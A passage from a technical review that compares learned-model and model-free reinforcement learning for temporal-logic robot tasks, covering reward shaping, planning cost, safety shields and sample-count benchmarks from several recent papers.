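where R is the original reward and Φ is positive in intermediate automaton states that the robot has not yet visited and 0 elsewhere. In the task with three goals, the robot therefore earns something for reaching the first. Over an endless run the added terms cancel, apart from a constant that depends only on the starting state, so shaping does not change which policies are optimal.

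Without shaping, the learned-model method needed 175 episodes on the three-goal task instead of 75, and its success rate after 75 episodes was only 5.7 per cent. The baseline needed 125 episodes. If the baseline also had shaping, the model and the search reduced training from 125 episodes to 75. If it did not, the learned-model method was slower than the baseline under the same reward, and its whole advantage on this task came from shaping.

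The paper does not make clear whether the baseline had the same reward as the Bayesian method. Hau and Abate call the baseline the "model-free, non-Bayesian version of our approach", which suggests that it did. But they also identify it with the published method of Hasanbeig and colleagues, which gives no reward for intermediate progress. Training the baseline both with and without that intermediate reward would answer the question.

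Two of the tasks provide indirect evidence of whether the learned model helps, because shaping cannot guide the robot in either. The automaton for F g₁ has no intermediate state, and the one for G up ∧ G ¬a is already accepting at the start. Both methods took 200 episodes on F g₁, which was run on the slippery grid. On G up ∧ G ¬a, which was run in Cartpole, the learned-model method took 180 episodes and the baseline took 250. The model therefore seems to have helped in Cartpole, where the motion is deterministic, but there is no clear evidence that it helped on the slippery grid.

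### The cost of planning

Counting episodes leaves out the computation between real steps. If the planner ran 1,000 simulations of 20 steps each, it would simulate 20,000 steps for every real one, while Q-learning would update a single table entry. Hau and Abate's pseudocode also updates the belief at every simulated step, which Guez and colleagues designed their search to avoid.

Hau and Abate report no running times. Their test systems are simulators, in which a step takes very little time, so the baseline may well have finished sooner despite needing more episodes. On a physical robot, where a single trial can take half a minute, saving 50 episodes could easily justify the extra computation. The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same trade-off for learned-model methods in general, which can often achieve the best possible sample complexity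 but need more memory and computation.

### Violations during training

A model lets the robot estimate the danger of an action before trying it again. The algorithm adds up the estimated probabilities of all next states that would violate the formula. With the counts above, the action "careful" has an estimated risk of 2/13, or about 0.15. An ordinary Q-table stores only one number per action, which combines the chance of success with the delay before the reward. A value of 0.8 might belong to a safe but slow action or to a quick but risky one.

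Hau and Abate used such an estimate in a cautious version of their method, which they tested on the second grid task. If the planner's top-ranked action has a one-step risk above a threshold, the robot takes the second-best action instead. After 40 training episodes, the cautious version averaged 18.7 ± 2.6 violations and the ordinary version 21.5 ± 2.7. This is a 13 per cent reduction, but the reported error ranges overlap.

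| Episodes | Violations, cautious version | Violations, ordinary version |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| 11–20 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| 21–30 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| 31–40 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

The look-ahead made no difference in the first ten episodes, probably because the model still contained too little data. The entire gain came in the next ten. A violation ends the episode, so about seven of the last 20 training episodes failed even with the look-ahead. But the cautious policy succeeded 97.7 per cent of the time in tests after episode 20, so most of the later violations probably came from exploration.

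The rule does not check the second-best action, which may be more dangerous than the one it replaces. Hau and Abate also compare only two versions of their own method, so the experiment does not show whether model-free learning causes more violations.

Looking one step ahead cannot reveal a danger that builds up slowly. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) combines Q-learning with a shield, a filter that blocks actions it rates as too risky. The shield is given the possible transitions and estimates their probabilities during training. In one test, the robot chooses one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. The more rewarding road carries a small risk at every step. With a look-ahead of 75 steps or fewer, the final policy had a 40.1 per cent chance of an accident, the same as without a shield. With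 100 steps, the chance was zero.

In another test, the robot collects rewards near a gravity well that can pull it in. The final policy crashed with probability 99.2 per cent without a shield, 47.1 per cent with a shield that looked six steps ahead and 4.0 per cent with one that looked 100 steps ahead. The average reward fell from 30.4 without a shield to 24.6 with the six-step shield and 8.3 with the 100-step shield. Brorholt and colleagues report that the shield also reduced violations during training in both environments. In an aircraft simulation, however, the shielded policy was unsafe in 8.3 per cent of episodes, compared with 7.3 per cent for the unshielded one.

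A model-free learner can look ahead too if it learns the risk separately from the reward. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses extra tables to estimate the probability of a violation within a given number of steps if a cautious backup policy takes over after the next action. If this probability is too high, the backup policy chooses the action instead. The paper compares this version with one that computes the risk from estimated transition probabilities. Both reached the required level of safety in almost all the small test environments, more reliably than the method of Hasanbeig and colleagues and other baselines.

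Look-ahead therefore does not require a model. However, if an engineer marks a new region as unsafe, a model remains usable, whereas the risk tables need further training.

### Two further comparisons with opposite results

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi, 2025) also found that learning a model reduces the number of samples needed. Its tasks, such as collecting a letter and a coffee and delivering both to an office, end after finitely many steps. The learner maximises a discounted reward that depends on an automaton's state. The table gives the number of training steps, averaged over ten sessions, until tests found no significant difference between the learned policy and the optimal one.

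| Grid | QRM (model-free) | R-Max (learned model) | QR-Max (learned model) | QR-MaxRM (learned model, automaton known) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 162,040 | 49,759 | 14,483 | 4,150 |
| 12 × 9 | 225,140 | 272,080 | 24,222 | 3,125 |
| 15 × 15 | 9,910,340 | 82,000 | 20,150 | 5,630 |

R-Max learns separate transition probabilities for every pair of robot state and automaton state, and on the second grid it was slower than the model-free method. QR-Max learns how the robot moves once and reuses the result for every automaton state, which made it 3 to 11 times as fast as R-Max. Storing a model therefore doesn't guarantee faster learning, and much of the gain comes from keeping the robot's motion separate from the automaton.

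Differences in exploration also contributed. The third grid has a nearby coffee machine worth a reward of 1 and a distant one worth 1,000. QRM kept returning to the nearby machine for millions of steps. The learned-model methods found the distant one much sooner because they assume that untried actions are valuable. A model-free learner could make the same assumption, so this result exaggerates the benefit of a model.

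By contrast, *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) reports that a model-free method needs far fewer samples. The method, Quasar, is Q-learning without discounting for reaching a target. Chang and Bansal prove that it converges to an optimal policy with probability 1 if the robot cannot stay forever among states where the run has not yet ended. This condition excludes the closed rooms in which undiscounted Q-learning gets stuck. The faster version of Quasar stores each episode and updates the Q-values from the last step back to the first.

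Chang and Bansal compared Quasar with the learned-model algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues on the nine benchmarks that Palasamudram's group had used. They counted the samples each algorithm needed to keep its estimate of the best success probability within 0.01 of the true value. Quasar reached this accuracy on all nine benchmarks, needing at most 215 samples on six of them. The learned-model algorithm reached it on only two within 36 hours, after 28 million and 930 million samples.

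Most of this gap comes from the benchmarks and the measure. On those six benchmarks the best success probability is 1. Quasar's first update of each value copies the value of the next state, so a single successful run sets the start state's estimate to 1, and would do so even if the true probability were 0.5. On a seventh benchmark the true value is 0.00002, so Quasar's initial estimate of 0 is already close enough.

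Chang and Bansal used the midpoint between the learned-model algorithm's upper and lower bounds as its estimate. These bounds can take much longer to converge than the policy. On Rabin 3, the midpoint needed 930 million samples, but in earlier tests by Palasamudram and colleagues the policy had stopped improving after about 454,000. Quasar provides no such bounds, so users cannot tell from its output how accurate the estimate is.

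The remaining benchmarks are Pacman and CSMA, where the best probabilities are about 0.55 and 0.5. On Pacman, Quasar needed roughly 10,000 samples, while the policy of Palasamudram and colleagues had stopped improving after 10 million. On CSMA, Quasar needed roughly 10 million, while their policy had stopped improving after 569 million. But both benchmarks violate Quasar's condition, so Chang and Bansal first collapsed the end components, which requires knowing the graph of possible transitions. The algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues is designed to find end components from samples, and its sample counts include the samples used to find them.
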